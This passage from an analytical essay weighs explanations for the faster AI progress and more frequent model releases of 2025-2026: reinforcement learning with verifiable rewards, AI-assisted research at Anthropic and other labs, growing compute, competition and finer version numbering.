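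The three measures that accelerated concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers. Epoch AI warns that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much. METR's time horizon, another widely quoted measure, also uses only coding tasks. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete in about half of its attempts. *METR Time Horizons* reports that it doubled about every 3.5 months among models from 2024 and 2025, twice as fast as the earlier trend.

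The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code without tools, and Epoch AI suggests that labs have not focused their training on this kind of set-up. The data also include only about a year of models that predate reasoning training, so a change in trend would be hard to detect.

WeirdML fits the third prediction poorly. A program can score its results too, so if automatic scoring were enough, its scores should also have risen faster. The results fit a narrower claim, that models improve fastest on the kinds of tasks labs train them on. A proper test would need a long record of scores on work that no program can judge, such as advice or fiction, and none of the four measures provides one.

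The data also cannot separate the effect of RLVR from the effects of two other changes that arrived within a few months of it: models began to write out long reasoning, and developers began to use more computing power on each answer. Both are closely connected to RLVR, since training with verifiable rewards taught models such as R1-Zero to reason at length.

### AI-assisted research as a rival explanation

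If AI agents write the code for experiments, training and evaluation, labs can develop new models faster whatever kind of reward they use. Bot Mutiny reports METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic. METR calls this guess substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025.

METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" before publication. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, said that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify.

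Doubling the rate of progress would take a very large increase in researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the arithmetic:

1. Capability depends on training compute and on how efficiently a lab uses it. If each supplied half of past progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency has to improve three times as fast to double the total. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses two to three times.
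2. Improving efficiency takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work speeds up, the required increase is the square of two to three, or four to nine times.
3. Discoveries become harder as the easy ones run out, so keeping up the faster pace might require about ten times as much work.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which matches surprisingly well. Self-reports are weak evidence, though, and data from OpenAI conflict with this one. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) summarises a November report in which OpenAI's researchers had increased their use of AI tokens by about 900% since July and were producing roughly eight times as much code, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off.

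More code need not mean much more research. In a discussion of Anthropic's figures, Thomas Kwa of METR and his readers considered a researcher who spends half the time coding. If every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding can only double the number of projects. An eightfold rise in code then means either that researchers have changed how they work or that much of the extra code is worth less. (Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.)

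#### One speed-up per lab

The blogger nostalgebraist (2026), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, makes the most direct argument that reinforcement learning explains faster AI progress better than AI-assisted research does. ECI growth at the industry's frontier roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, around when reasoning models arrived. That speed-up occurred at OpenAI, while Anthropic's growth showed no similar increase until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled.

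Each lab therefore sped up its releases once, by a factor of about two, but at different times. Nobody credited coding agents with the first speed-up, because agents in 2024 were not good enough. Nostalgebraist argues that it would be odd if two such similar changes had unrelated causes. Anthropic may have scaled up reinforcement learning for reasoning a year later than OpenAI.

The argument is a good reason to doubt METR's 80%, but the main evidence that Anthropic was late is the speed-up that its lateness is supposed to explain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already gained seven points over its predecessor with nearly the same pretraining loss, so post-training was adding a good deal at Anthropic before late 2025. Independent evidence of how much reinforcement learning Anthropic did each quarter would settle the matter. METR saw such data, but it isn't public.

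A move to large-scale reinforcement learning should raise the rate of progress once, while AI-assisted research should keep raising it as the assistants improve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says the public models alone could be read as a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview, followed by growth at the old rate. Adding the unreleased models rules out that reading and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times.

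But dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.6 to 1.7 times the old one fits the data about as well. The same re-analysis notes that two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring as a major factor. A third favoured an explanation that Anthropic redacted, described only as something other than AI. There are too few models, and the margins of error are too wide, to tell from the graph whether the slope changed once or several times.

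#### Evidence from other labs

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. The October statement deserves more weight because it came with measurements, unlike his remark.

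OpenAI's pretraining improved unusually fast in 2026. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests this happened because OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then released the research accumulated over that time in one model, code-named Spud, around March 2026. On this account, OpenAI could then quickly use computing power it already had. The explanation is a guess from public information, but it doesn't depend on RLVR or AI research assistants.

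The two main explanations also overlap. The coding agents that help researchers got much of their skill from training with automatic checks. Even if METR is right about the 80%, RLVR may have caused part of the acceleration indirectly, by making those agents useful. The agents can also do some of the preparation that slows RLVR down.

None of this evidence is directly about releases. An AI assistant can help prepare a revision faster, but it does much less to shorten rollouts or safety testing.

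### Compute, competition and smaller steps

Labs have far more computing power than in 2024, and their revenue pays for still more. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts the combined revenue growth of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and an annualised eight times in early 2026.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration in the capability of Anthropic's models. Most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). However, METR was not explaining the number of releases. A lab with twice the machines can train two modest models at once instead of one large one, which doubles $N$ in the formula without making either model better.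 Compute may therefore explain more of the rise in releases than of the rise in capability.

Segreto attributes the continuing pressure to competition and predicts that a lab that slows down will lose paying customers within a quarter. That risk would encourage labs to release an improvement as soon as it is ready instead of saving it for a larger launch. This explanation fits Anthropic's smaller steps in 2025 but not Meta, which faced the same competitors and released no frontier model for over a year. No published study measures how much competition affects release timing.

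Finer version numbering is the explanation for more frequent releases that the data support most clearly. Segreto describes labs moving from saving everything for an annual flagship to shipping smaller updates in between, and notes that they can make this change only once. If each Anthropic release in 2025 was half as large as in 2024, the change accounts for that year's entire increase in frequency. Extrapolating Anthropic's trend gives a new model every day by about 2031, but Segreto doubts that projection because halving the time between releases again would need a new cause, such as faster training or automated research.

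RLVR may have made small updates more attractive, because each training run on an existing base model can produce a measurable gain. But labs could produce new models at short intervals without it. In 2022, months before it released its first Claude, Anthropic was retraining its chat models about once a week on fresh human labels.
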